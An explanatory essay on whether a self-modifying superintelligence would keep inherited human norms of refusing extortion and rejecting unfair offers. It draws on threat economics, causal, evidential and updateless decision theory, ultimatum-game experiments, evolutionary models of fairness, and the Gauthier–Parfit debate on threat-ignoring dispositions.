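# Would a self-improving superintelligence keep human norms against giving in to extortion?

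## Extortion, inherited norms and reflection

Extortion is threatening to do something harmful, which one would not otherwise want to do, to make the target concede something. People often refuse to give in even when the threatened harm would be worse for them than conceding. This disposition is the refusal norm. Many people also have a fairness norm, which leads them to reject offers they see as unfair even when accepting would leave them better off.

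AI developers train their systems on human writing and on human judgments of what a good answer looks like. An AI may therefore end up with either disposition as an inherited norm, meaning that the disposition comes from that training and not from the AI working out that refusing is to its advantage. If a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could examine and rewrite its own goals and ways of deciding, a process usually called reflection, it might reject the norm as irrational, keep it, or replace it.

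*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on when extortion is profitable, gives an example that shows why the answer isn't obvious. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob gives her $1,000. If Bob pays, Alice ends with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Once she has made the threat, Bob loses less by paying if he believes her.

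If Alice always carries out refused threats and Bob yields with probability p, a threat gains her $1,000 with probability p and loses her $500 with probability 1 − p. She profits on average only when 1,000p > 500(1 − p), which means p is above one third. If Bob would yield one time in four and Alice predicts this correctly, she leaves him alone and he keeps his whole $10,000. His stubbornness saves him money by deterring threats, but that benefit is not part of the payoffs he compares once Alice has threatened him.

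The threshold rises with Alice's costs. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, threatening Bob would make sense only if he gave in more than five times in six. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a companion essay, gives Bob his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in reply, a refused threat costs Alice $2,500 and the threshold is about 71%.

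The assumption that Alice always follows through is odd, since pressing the button after a refusal costs her $500 and gets her nothing. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, treated this as the threatener's basic difficulty. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so she has to make it plausible enough to work. Alice's threat doesn't have to be very plausible, because Bob would lose $10,000 if she pressed the button and only $1,000 if he paid. Paying has the lower expected cost if he thinks the chance of her pressing it after a refusal is above one in ten.

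### What makes a demand extortion

Whether a demand is extortion depends on what would have happened without it, as well as on the payoffs. Alice and Bob both prefer a payment to the button being pressed, just as a buyer and a seller both prefer a sale to no sale. But when Alice offers Bob a bicycle for $1,000, her implicit threat is only to walk away. If he declines, he still has his $10,000, as he would have without the offer. *Extortion and trade negotiations* states this difference as a condition on the ordering of outcomes. In extortion, a victim who resists and suffers the threatened act ends up worse off than under the default, and the extorter would also prefer the default to carrying out the threat.

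Warnings also differ from extortion in that the person giving a warning would act even if they could not communicate. If pressing the button instead earned Alice $500, she would press it whether or not she could talk to Bob, and telling him that $1,000 will stop her would give him a way out that he would not otherwise have. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, bases a legal test on this difference. A threat is contrived if the threatened action would not have occurred had no threat been possible; otherwise it is an uncontrived warning. His main example is the Affordable Care Act, in which the US Congress threatened to withdraw existing funds for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, from states that refused to expand it. Congress preferred the old programme to no programme, so it would have kept paying if it could not make the threat, which made the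 threat contrived. If Congress had thought the old programme worse than no programme, the same statement would have been a warning.

Bob can face the same numbers from a natural hazard, such as a flood that will destroy $10,000 of his property unless he spends $1,000 on sandbags. His character doesn't affect the chance of rain, so refusing to buy the sandbags would only leave him $9,000 worse off. Refusal also deters nothing when people warn Bob of harm they would do anyway. It can deter only someone who, when deciding whether to make a demand, considers how Bob will respond.

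All of this depends on a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise, and writers define that baseline differently. Elhauge's baseline is a world in which no threat could be made. He contrasts it with that of the philosopher Robert Nozick, who also considered what the threatener morally ought to do and sometimes used what the victim had expected beforehand. The strategist Thomas Schelling asked whether, just before speaking, the threatener would already have found the act to be in her interest. Suppose Alice signs a contract that fines her $1,000 if Bob has not paid by Friday and she has not pressed the button. She would now rather press the button than pay the fine, so she is merely warning Bob by Schelling's definition, but she is still extorting him by Elhauge's, because she would never have signed if she had no means of threatening him. Elhauge's baseline seems better for a norm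 that AI systems might apply to one another, because a program that can rewrite itself could very easily bind itself to carry out a threat, and under Schelling's baseline it would then no longer count as an extorter.

Even when people agree on a definition of extortion, they disagree about the facts. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The American default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans did in Turkey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* raises the case of someone who demands an exorbitant payment for easily rescuing a drowning woman. If she has no right to be rescued, the demand may be neither a threat nor coercion, which is hard to accept. An AI that learns from people to refuse extortion must also learn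 a baseline for judging what counts as extortion, and the people it learns from don't agree on one.

### Three ways of holding the norm

Three AI systems might all refuse Alice's demand for different reasons. Those reasons determine what happens when each system can revise itself.

One of them values refusing extortion for its own sake. When it considers a change that would make it yield, it judges the change by its current values, and by those values a future of yielding is worse. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* illustrates the general point with Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone and turns down a pill that would make him want to, because he foresees what he would do after taking it. However, *Preference stability* notes that a less advanced system might not understand which modifications lead to which outcomes, so it could lose the value by accident. Even an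 AI that still values refusal can pay Alice if it cares more about what she would destroy.

Another system refuses as a policy, a rule fixing what it does in each situation it might observe, and keeps the rule because a low p deters extorters. For this system, reflecting on the rule means recalculating whether its effects justify it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats the American practice of not paying ransoms in a similar way. According to the paper, the major Western powers all signed a commitment not to pay, but only the United States and Britain stick to it. Other countries may pay because their circumstances differ (for instance, they may care less about their international prestige).

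Refusing can sometimes be the worse policy. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter with twenty targets, who may want one of them to resist because burning down one shop keeps the other nineteen in line. At Alice's prices, the extorter would spend $500 to secure up to $19,000, and the one-third threshold no longer applies, because it assumed that she gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Refusal is the better policy again when one government faces many potential hostage-takers, since giving in would encourage the others and the hostage-takers have no further targets to impress. A system that refuses only as a policy would therefore have reason to check which situation it was in, and it could end up with a narrower rule than the one it started with.

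The remaining system refuses out of habit, because the people in its training data refused. Nobody, including the system, has examined why. It has no goal that would lead it to protect the habit, and it hasn't calculated that refusing is worthwhile. If it noticed the habit, it would check whether refusing serves its other goals. Depending on what those are, it might endorse the habit as good policy or delete it as a quirk.

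Training on human behaviour could produce any of the three, and we can't tell which one a system has just by watching it refuse. The human norm is also hard to classify. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that many people feel strongly about not giving in because giving in invites more extortion. If so, people hold the norm as a principle, but it exists because of its effects, and it is unclear whether an AI would learn the principle or the concern for those effects.

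### Reflective stability and three decision theories

A disposition or decision procedure is reflectively stable when a system that has it would choose to keep it even if it could change it. The glossary entry *Reflective stability* gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It builds only successors with the same goal, because any others would make fewer paperclips. As this example shows, a stable disposition need not be a good one. The entry contrasts this machine with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected value reaches a set level. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but it may equally approve of building a maximizer, since it expects the maximizer's results to be good enough too. So a system that merely finds its norm against giving in to extortion acceptable might find dropping the norm just as acceptable, in which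 case the norm is not stable.

A self-improving superintelligence can also revise its decision procedure. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* argues that an AI with a bad decision theory would immediately change to a better one, and that anything its designers had inferred from the old theory would no longer hold. It concedes that this is only roughly right, because an environment could punish or reward an AI for having particular source code. Three decision procedures matter most for extortion.

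An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. By the time Bob reads Alice's message, he can't cause her not to have sent it, so he compares $9,000 with nothing and pays if he believes her. If Alice also follows CDT, she won't press the button after a refusal unless she has bound herself beforehand, because pressing it would only lose her $500. If Bob knows this, he can ignore her. A CDT agent is therefore easy to extort and bad at extorting others, which may give one that can rewrite its own code a reason to stop following CDT.

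Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. An act can be good news because it correlates with a good outcome, even if it doesn't cause that outcome. If Alice predicts Bob well, then learning that he would refuse is good news, since she has probably left him alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists EDT among the theories on which Bob should refuse if his refusing makes it sufficiently likely that no threat was ever made. That seems right only while Bob doesn't know whether Alice has threatened him. Once he has received her threat, refusing can no longer be evidence that she never made it. His choice is still evidence about how much money he will end up with, and if he follows EDT he will usually pay, unless refusing is also evidence about later threats or about whether Alice will carry out this one.

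Updateless reasoning means choosing the policy that looks best before taking one's observations into account, and then following it. Wei Dai first described its best-known form, updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Before taking into account whether he has received a message, an updateless Bob compares how he would fare as a payer and as a refuser. If Alice predicts him accurately, she threatens payers, who end with $9,000, and leaves refusers alone, so they keep their $10,000. He therefore refuses, and he would still refuse if a message turned up, provided that his policy had made one unlikely enough. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* presents this as a solution to dynamic inconsistency, which means wanting on Monday to be bound to a choice that one will not want to make on Tuesday. A causal Bob who expects Alice's threat has this problem.

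Updateless reasoning is also useful to threateners. In an example from the same entry, a woman vows to hunt down anyone who steals from her. Carrying out the vow after a theft leaves her worse off and recovers nothing, but being someone who would do it is worthwhile if it deters most thieves. If Alice reasons this way, she may press the button.

### Acausal threats and threats carried out

An acausal threat is a threat between parties who cannot affect each other causally and act only on predictions or models of each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them, but each has an accurate model of the other. Alice works out that Bob would change something in his region to suit her if he believed that she would otherwise create things he hates in hers. Bob, using his model of Alice, works out that she has realized this. Alice's reason to make the threat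 depends entirely on p, the probability that Bob would give in, as estimated from her model of him.

Better prediction does not determine whether the target or the threatener prevails. For agents who can simulate each other perfectly, *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds two outcomes equally plausible at first sight. In one, the threatener foresees that the target will not give in, and so gives up. In the other, the threatener verifiably commits to carrying out the threat, and the target foresees this and gives in. It is also possible that both have committed themselves and the threatener carries out the threat.

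That last outcome is pure waste. Alice and Bob own $20,000 between them if she never threatens him or if he pays, but only $9,500 if she presses the button. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial version, in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. If he stays, she may spend the money only to make things worse for him.

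Extortion can lead to worse harms than lost money. A threatener has reason to pick whatever harm the target minds most, and if the target cares about the welfare of others, that may be their suffering. A superintelligence might be able to cause such suffering on an enormous scale. For this reason, *Factors of extortion scenarios* classes threats among the agential s-risks, which are risks of vast suffering caused by agents' choices.

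The amount of such harm depends on how many threats extorters make and how many of those their targets refuse. With a norm of refusal, extorters make fewer threats, but targets refuse more of them. If Alice correctly predicts that Bob will refuse and has nobody else to impress, she makes no threat and no harm follows. If she wrongly expects him to give in, or wants to make an example of him, his refusal brings about harm that giving in would have prevented.

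## Rejecting unfair offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one person, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested share. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing and the game ends. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to stop the proposer from getting $8.

A low offer isn't extortion, because a responder who rejects it ends up with nothing, just as she would have without any offer. But she has the same difficulty Bob had with Alice, since rejecting can earn her money only by influencing what proposers offer.

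*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) sets out the standard analysis. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible. This is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan remains the best one at every point the game could reach. Every other division can also be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing plans alone. If the responder plans to reject anything below $5 and the proposer knows it, his best offer is $5, and her plan costs her nothing because she never has to carry it out. Her plan is weak because she would regret carrying it out if he offered $2 anyway, much as Alice would regret having to press her button.

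### What people do

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first ultimatum game experiment, which used sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk summarises the results in a set of lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The 21 proposers offered 37% of the sum on average, and seven offered half. When they played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

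Later experiments confirmed that people reject money. Oosterbeek and colleagues reviewed 37 papers and found an average offer of 40%. According to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (2025), responders in rich Western societies almost always accept 40% to 50% and reject offers below 20% about half the time. Güth and Kocher describe a steeper drop, with acceptance rates quickly approaching zero below 20%. Very low offers are unprofitable on either account, and Güth and Kocher report that proposers earn most by offering either half or about 40%.

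The norm varies between populations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich led experiments in small-scale societies, where behaviour varied far more than it does among students. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* mentions experiments outside student populations in which people also rejected offers of more than half. Güth and Kocher cite a comparison in which Tibetans accepted offers more readily than Han Chinese did, but say the well-known classifications of cultures don't really explain such differences. An AI trained on human behaviour could inherit any of several versions of the norm, or a blend of them.

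Responders who rejected an offer on principle also gave up only a few marks. The economist Matthew Rabin's theory of fairness implies that people care relatively less about fairness as the stakes rise. If that is right, people would reject an unfair offer worth a year's income less often than small-stakes experiments suggest.

Experimenters can't let subjects rewrite their own dispositions, but they have varied how long responders think and how much practice they get. In the studies that Güth and Kocher survey, responders who had to wait before answering rejected fewer unfair offers, and responders under time pressure rejected more, at least until they had played a few times. When responders could choose whether to wait, they rarely did. Experience, by contrast, made people less willing to accept low offers. In one experiment, people played 100 rounds with changing partners and quickly converged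 on offering and demanding equal shares. Because their partners changed, responders couldn't build a reputation, so they weren't rejecting low offers simply to get better ones later. These results don't support the idea that people reject low offers only until they understand the game, but it would be a stretch to infer from them what a superintelligence would do.

Responders also react to things other than the amount offered. In one variant, the proposer could choose not to find out what the responder would receive, and responders then accepted almost every offer. In another, responders had to answer without knowing the offer. Most accepted, but a few in one study refused, apparently because they thought responders should have a policy of occasionally punishing proposers, to keep the exploitation of responders in general from escalating.

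### How a costly disposition could arise

Thomas Schelling showed how people can bargain better by committing themselves, that is, by restricting their own later choices. The economist Robert Frank extended the idea to emotions. A responder who becomes furious at insulting offers will reject $2 even if she knows it is more than nothing, and proposers who know this will offer more. Her anger acts as a commitment, which fits the finding that a cooling-off period reduces rejections. It also suggests a problem for an AI that can edit itself, since anger binds the responder only because she can't switch it off at will.

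*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) models how a disposition to reject unfair offers could evolve. Its simplest model has three main types of player, who take turns proposing and responding. Selfish players offer little and accept anything. Fair players offer a lot and reject low offers. Lenient players offer a lot but accept anything. Types that earn more become more common through imitation or inheritance.

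If players know nothing about each other's past, the selfish type takes over, and this can happen even when almost everyone starts out fair. When everyone offers a lot, lenient players earn no less than others, so their number drifts up and down by chance. Once there are enough of them, players who offer little do well and the selfish type spreads.

Information about past behaviour changes this. Suppose that generous proposers sometimes find out that a responder accepts low offers, and then offer her slightly less. Lenient players now earn less than fair ones even where everyone is generous, so they no longer spread and make it possible for selfish players to take over. Populations of fair players and of selfish players are both stable, and which type wins depends on the starting mix. If the high offer is 40% and proposers cut it by 5 percentage points for responders known to accept low offers,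 fair players beat selfish ones whenever their starting share is above 35%. Random variation favours the fair type in the long run.

Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players who could make any offer and set any minimum demand. When nobody learned which offers others had accepted, both offers and demands fell close to zero. As more players heard about each accepted offer, both rose towards half.

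This result, however, depends on the model excluding players who demand more as responders than they would keep for themselves as proposers. Nowak and colleagues explain that without this restriction, if proposers know each responder's minimum exactly, evolution drives responders to demand almost the whole sum. Responders in the model benefit from having a known minimum, and only the restriction keeps that minimum near half. An AI that kept the fairness norm only because it benefited from doing so might therefore have reason to raise its demands well beyond anything a human would call fair.

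In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) tried to explain fairness without appealing to reputation. In their simulations, players copy successful strategies but often make mistakes, and sometimes adopt a random new strategy. For a range of settings, average offers were between 30% and 50%, and the minimum share responders would accept averaged between 25% and 40%, close to what people do. A responder who rejects a low offer loses little compared with the proposer, so players who demand a minimum share can persist when success only weakly affects who is copied.

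Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, found that these numbers came mainly from the way the simulation generated new strategies. It drew each new demand at random between zero and everything, so new demands averaged half and kept pulling the population upwards. When they made new strategies small variations on old ones, offers and demands stayed lower unless they weakened selection further. Weakening selection can produce any average between zero and half, so matching the human average is only weak support for the model. Rand and colleagues had also tried small variations and reported qualitatively similar results, but Akdeniz and van Veelen have a second objection that applies to both versions. If rejecting never brings a benefit, the most common minimum demand should be zero, with higher demands becoming steadily rarer, but experiments don't find this pattern.

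The published version of *Evolution and the ultimatum game* concludes that the data count against every model in which rejecting an offer has no benefit, but do not rule out explanations based on commitment. If human refusals were leftover noise, an AI that inherited the norm and examined it would find no reason to keep it. If they work as commitments, the AI would have a reason to keep the norm wherever others know that it refuses unfair offers and adjust their offers.

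### Whether others can see the disposition

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied this condition for two-person games in general. In their model, preferences determine how people behave, but objective payoffs determine which preferences spread. For example, someone might reject unfair offers because she hates them, but only the money she earns affects how common her preferences become. The model covers cases where players see each other's preferences always, never or some of the time.

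If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with objective payoffs, and every strict equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by deviating, is stable. A preference that leads its owner to give up some payoff can make up for the loss only if others see it and treat her differently as a result. Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, conclude from the wider literature that evolution favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed.

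Dekel and colleagues found that some strict equilibria may stop being stable if players see each other's preferences perfectly, even if only rarely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this result depends on the quality of the information. If the signals about preferences are almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable no matter how often players receive them.

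None of this proves that fairness wins when proposers can see which responders would reject low offers. Fair and unfair divisions can be equally efficient in the ultimatum game, since a population that makes and accepts tiny offers divides just as much money as one that splits everything equally. Equal splits can still be Nash equilibria when proposers can't see who would reject, but a responder then gains no advantage from actually being someone who would.

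The parallel with a reflecting AI is useful but loose, because evolution keeps whichever preferences earned more, whereas a reflecting AI chooses among dispositions according to the goals it already has. If the AI values fairness for its own sake, it may keep the norm even when nobody can see that it has it and keeping it loses money. If it holds the norm only as a useful policy, visibility matters roughly as it does in the model. But the AI could change its disposition after someone has inspected it, perhaps just before the offer arrives. The proposer would need to know that the AI rejects low offers now and will still reject them when it receives his. He might learn this from its code, but only if he also understood how the AI would revise itself.

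### A graded rule

A system that kept its fairness norm as a policy might not keep it in the human form. A responder who rejects every offer below $5 gives proposers a reason to offer $5, but she gets nothing whenever someone offers less, even by mistake. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that she sometimes accept unfair offers, but rarely enough that proposers would not earn more on average by making them.

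Suppose there is $10 to divide and the responder considers $5 fair. A proposer who offers $2 keeps $8 if she accepts and gets nothing if she rejects, so if she accepts with probability *a*, he expects 8*a* dollars. He could have had $5 for certain by making the fair offer. To make the low offer worse for him than the fair one, she needs 8*a* < 5, or *a* < 5/8. In general, if the total is *S*, her fair share is *F* and he offers *x* < *F*, she should accept with a probability below (*S* − *F*)/(*S* − *x*).

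| Offer out of $10 | Proposer keeps | Probability of accepting must be below | Responder's average at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 (63%) | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 |

At exactly these limits, the proposer would be indifferent between the unfair offer and the fair one, so the responder accepts with a probability slightly below them. Yudkowsky has the responder go further below the limit the more unfair the offer is, so that a proposer expects to earn less by offering $3 than by offering $4. Other rules also make $5 the best offer, such as accepting $2 with probability 2/10, $4 with probability 4/10 and so on. But the responder would then reject $2 four times in five, when rejecting it slightly more than three times in eight is enough.

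People seem to be too lenient with slightly unfair offers and too harsh with very unfair ones. They accept $4 almost every time, so a proposer who offers it makes nearly $6 on average, whereas the graded rule would keep his average payoff just below $5. If they accept $2 about half the time, a proposer who offers it averages about $4, so they reject it more often than they need to. If the aim is only to make unfair offers unprofitable, a system that reviewed this behaviour would have a reason to reject $4 more often and $2 less often.

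Human responders can produce something like the graded rule without randomising. If each has a fixed minimum and the proposer can't tell whom he is facing, he can only estimate the probability that an offer will be accepted. With $10 to split, offering $2 earns him less on average than an even split that is sure to be accepted if fewer than five in eight responders would take the $2. An AI whose minimum is known exactly would have to randomise to get the same effect.

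Mikhail Samin has extended the rule to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In his version, both get −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, both get 0. Samin takes the fair outcome to be a coin toss over who swerves, which is worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 to each of them. Suppose the other driver has committed himself to going straight. If you swerve with probability *s*, his expected payoff is 5*s* − 100(1 − *s*), which is below 2 when *s* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. So you can give in 97% of the time and he would still have done better to agree to the coin toss. Your average payoff is then about −4. You would get −100 by never swerving and −1 by always swerving, but always swerving would reward him for committing himself.

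For Alice's threat against Bob, the same calculation gives a much stricter limit of one third. If Bob pays just under one third of the time and she threatens him anyway, he keeps about $3,000 on average, compared with nothing if he always refuses. The limit is stricter because pressing the button costs Alice fairly little, while a crash would be terrible for the other driver. If pressing it cost her only $10, the limit would be below 1%. The graded rule is therefore hardly different from never giving in when an opponent can do great harm while losing almost nothing itself.

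### What the graded rule assumes

The rule works only if the proposer can predict how the responder will decide and takes this into account. If he would offer $2 whatever she does, she loses money by rejecting it. However, she can't make an exception for every proposer who has bound himself to offering $2, because proposers would then have a reason to bind themselves. Samin answers that she should treat a proposer as a natural hazard only if he didn't become inflexible in the hope that people like her would give in. This requires her to know why he is inflexible.

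Alice can use the same reasoning as Bob and refuse to let his policy change hers. The rule specifies how often Bob should pay if he can influence Alice in this way, but it doesn't show that he can.

Bob also needs to know Alice's payoffs to work out how often he can safely give in. Samin advises always refusing if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs, and otherwise giving in only as often as you can be sure won't make the threat worthwhile. An AI that was bad at estimating other people's payoffs would therefore refuse far more often than the rule would require with accurate estimates.

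To reject unfair offers, an agent first needs a standard for what is fair. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises Yudkowsky's earlier proposal for bargaining with agents who have different ideas of fairness. It gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The mathematics takes these sets as given, and two AIs could start with different ones.

Human judgments of fairness also depend on how people got their roles. In experiments described by Güth and Kocher, participants bid for the two roles and paid about twice as much to be proposers as to be responders. They then hardly ever split the money equally, and responders' shares were about a third. If a third is fair rather than half, a responder can accept $2 out of $10 with a probability of up to 5/6 instead of 5/8. An AI could work out that a graded rule is better than a fixed minimum and still rely on its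 human training for the share it treats as fair.

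## Gauthier and Parfit on being disposed to ignore threats

Bob is better off if Alice knows that he refuses to pay extorters, but if she threatens him anyway, he is better off paying. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether, if it was rational for Bob to become someone who ignores threats, it is also rational for him to ignore one that will be carried out.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two people sharing a desert island. Both are transparent, meaning neither can deceive the other, and at first neither ever does what they believe will be worse for themselves. Then one, the bomber, makes himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other, his captive, to work for him by threatening to explode it. Killing him wouldn't help her, because the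 bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number.

She can free herself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats even when this is worse for her. The bomber can see that she has changed and that threatening her would now only get him blown up, so he stops. One day he forgets, and tells her he will set off the bomb unless she gives him a coconut she has just picked. She knows that he means it, but she refuses, and they both die.

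Parfit thinks she was right to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse to give up the coconut. David Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that an act can be rational because it follows from a way of deciding that serves the agent well, even if another act would be better for her at the time.

### When the benefit comes first

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, raises the same difficulty in a case with no threat. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. A brain scanner will detect whether you intend to drink it. If you do, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m., and you can keep it even if you never drink the toxin.

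You would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire, but by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. If you expect to reason this way tomorrow, you don't really intend to drink it. Planning to change your mind after midnight doesn't count as intending to drink it, and the contract rules out hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka concludes that people can't form intentions at will, because an intention rests on reasons for doing the act, and the money is a reason only to intend to drink the toxin.

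Kavka had earlier made similar points about deterrence, where the intention is conditional. A government may prevent a nuclear attack by intending to retaliate, but if an attack happens anyway, retaliating would kill huge numbers of people and prevent nothing. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) describes a split over such cases. Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis treated making the threat and carrying it out as separate questions, while Dworkin and Gauthier thought that carrying out a justified threat needed no further justification.

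Deterrence differs from the toxin puzzle because you would drink the toxin after getting what you wanted, whereas a government retaliates only after failing to get what it wanted. Bob is in the government's position, because Alice wouldn't have threatened him if his disposition to refuse had worked.

### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tried to show that self-interested people have reason to act morally. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines its main argument, which is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this brings the greatest benefit one can achieve in dealing with them, and that it is then rational to act on that disposition. According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier at first accepted that this also made it rational to refuse the coconut, and wrote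 "We are unmoved".

Gauthier later explained the step from disposition to act with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that. She will help him only if she believes that he will help her in return. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he is a poor liar. The argument then runs as follows:

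1. The farmer's aim is that his life go as well as possible, which can include whatever he cares about and not only his own comfort.
2. He does better if they help each other than if each harvests alone, and to get her help he must sincerely assure her that he will return it.
3. He can't sincerely assure her of this if he expects that, once she has helped him, he will have sufficient reason not to help her.
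4. If he judges each act only by its consequences from then on, he will have exactly that reason. He ends up harvesting alone, so his way of deciding has defeated his aim.
5. He should therefore judge ways of deciding by their whole effect on his aim, including the options they make available to him. He does better with one that leads him to honour such assurances.
6. An act is rational if the best way of deciding would select it. So it is rational for him to help her, even though by then he would gain more by leaving for Florida.

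Someone could accept everything up to the fifth step and still say that the farmer has merely found it useful to become irrational. On this view, an act can come from a useful disposition without being rational, just as a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier rejects the comparison. Truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, but he thinks acts have no similar standard apart from the best way of choosing them.

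He would therefore drink the toxin. If the billionaire allowed it, you would presumably agree to be strapped to a couch overnight, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. Deciding to drink it would earn you the same money without the night on the couch.

### When a plan has gone badly

Gauthier doesn't think people should stick to every commitment. Suppose you sincerely promise to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would barely inconvenience them, you should break the promise.

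By his test, you should follow through on a commitment if you expect your life to go at least as well that way as it would have gone had you never made it. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and you should do whatever is best now. If you offer $100 for something that the seller would have sold for $50, you should still pay the $100 as long as it is worth $100 to you, because you are no worse off than if you had made no offer.

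Threats usually fail this test. Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops helping. If the other stops anyway and the threatener carries out her threat, she ends up with a ruined lane, which she likes less than maintaining it alone. She would have been better off never making the threat, so she shouldn't carry it out. If she knows this beforehand, she can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier recognised that this undercut his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

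Gauthier makes an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. But no policy can justify carrying out what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one whose harm to the threatener would outweigh everything she has gained or could expect to gain from the policy.

Gauthier mentions a policy of resisting threats only in passing, but the test also applies to it because, as Parfit points out, ignoring threats can be seen as carrying out a threat to ignore them. Suppose Bob's policy has already deterred ten extorters who would each have taken $1,000, and Alice now demands the same amount anyway. If he refuses, he loses $10,000. Without the policy he would have paid eleven times and lost $11,000, so under this test he should refuse. If the policy had deterred only three extorters, he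 would have lost just $4,000 without it. The policy would then have proved a mistake, and he should pay Alice, leaving aside future demands.

If Alice can see how Bob decides, she can threaten a harm that outweighs everything the policy has gained him and leaves him no future in which to gain more. Bob would then pay, so the policy can't protect him against threats that large. Gauthier's limit prevents Alice from sincerely making threats that would ruin her if she carried them out, but ruining Bob costs her only $500.

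### Parfit's reply

Parfit gives another example, based on Schelling's work on commitment. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. It was rational to take the drug, but the man still acts irrationally while under its influence. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

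Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behaviour was useful, because it convinced the robber, and so it was rational on any view. Parfit therefore changed the example so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, which achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, this is still rational, because it results from a disposition that was in the man's interests. That is hard to accept, and it suggests that a useful disposition doesn't justify everything it leads to.

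Parfit also considers people who can become threat-ignorers only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. They might then have a self-interested reason to acquire this belief, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. But if the self-interest theory of rationality is true, the belief is false, because ignoring a threat can be worse for them than giving in. If the theory is false, then the fact that it implies they should acquire the belief is no evidence that the belief is true.

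Gauthier narrowed his claim between *Morals by Agreement* and Parfit's second reply. He now held that acting on a disposition is rational only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. The captive loses that reason when the bomber makes his fatal threat, so she may give him the coconut. Parfit responds with a case in which ignoring threats once saved her life and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If she hands over the coconut, she will soon be free. But her disposition has still done her more good than harm, so Gauthier's revised view implies that it would be rational for her to refuse and die. His 1994 test seems to give the same answer, since without the disposition she would already be dead.

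Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be worth having at the moment of acting. That would let the captive live, but it would also let the farmer leave for Florida once his neighbour has helped, because being trustworthy is then no longer useful to him. Gauthier could not easily give up this case, since he wanted to show that keeping such agreements is rational.

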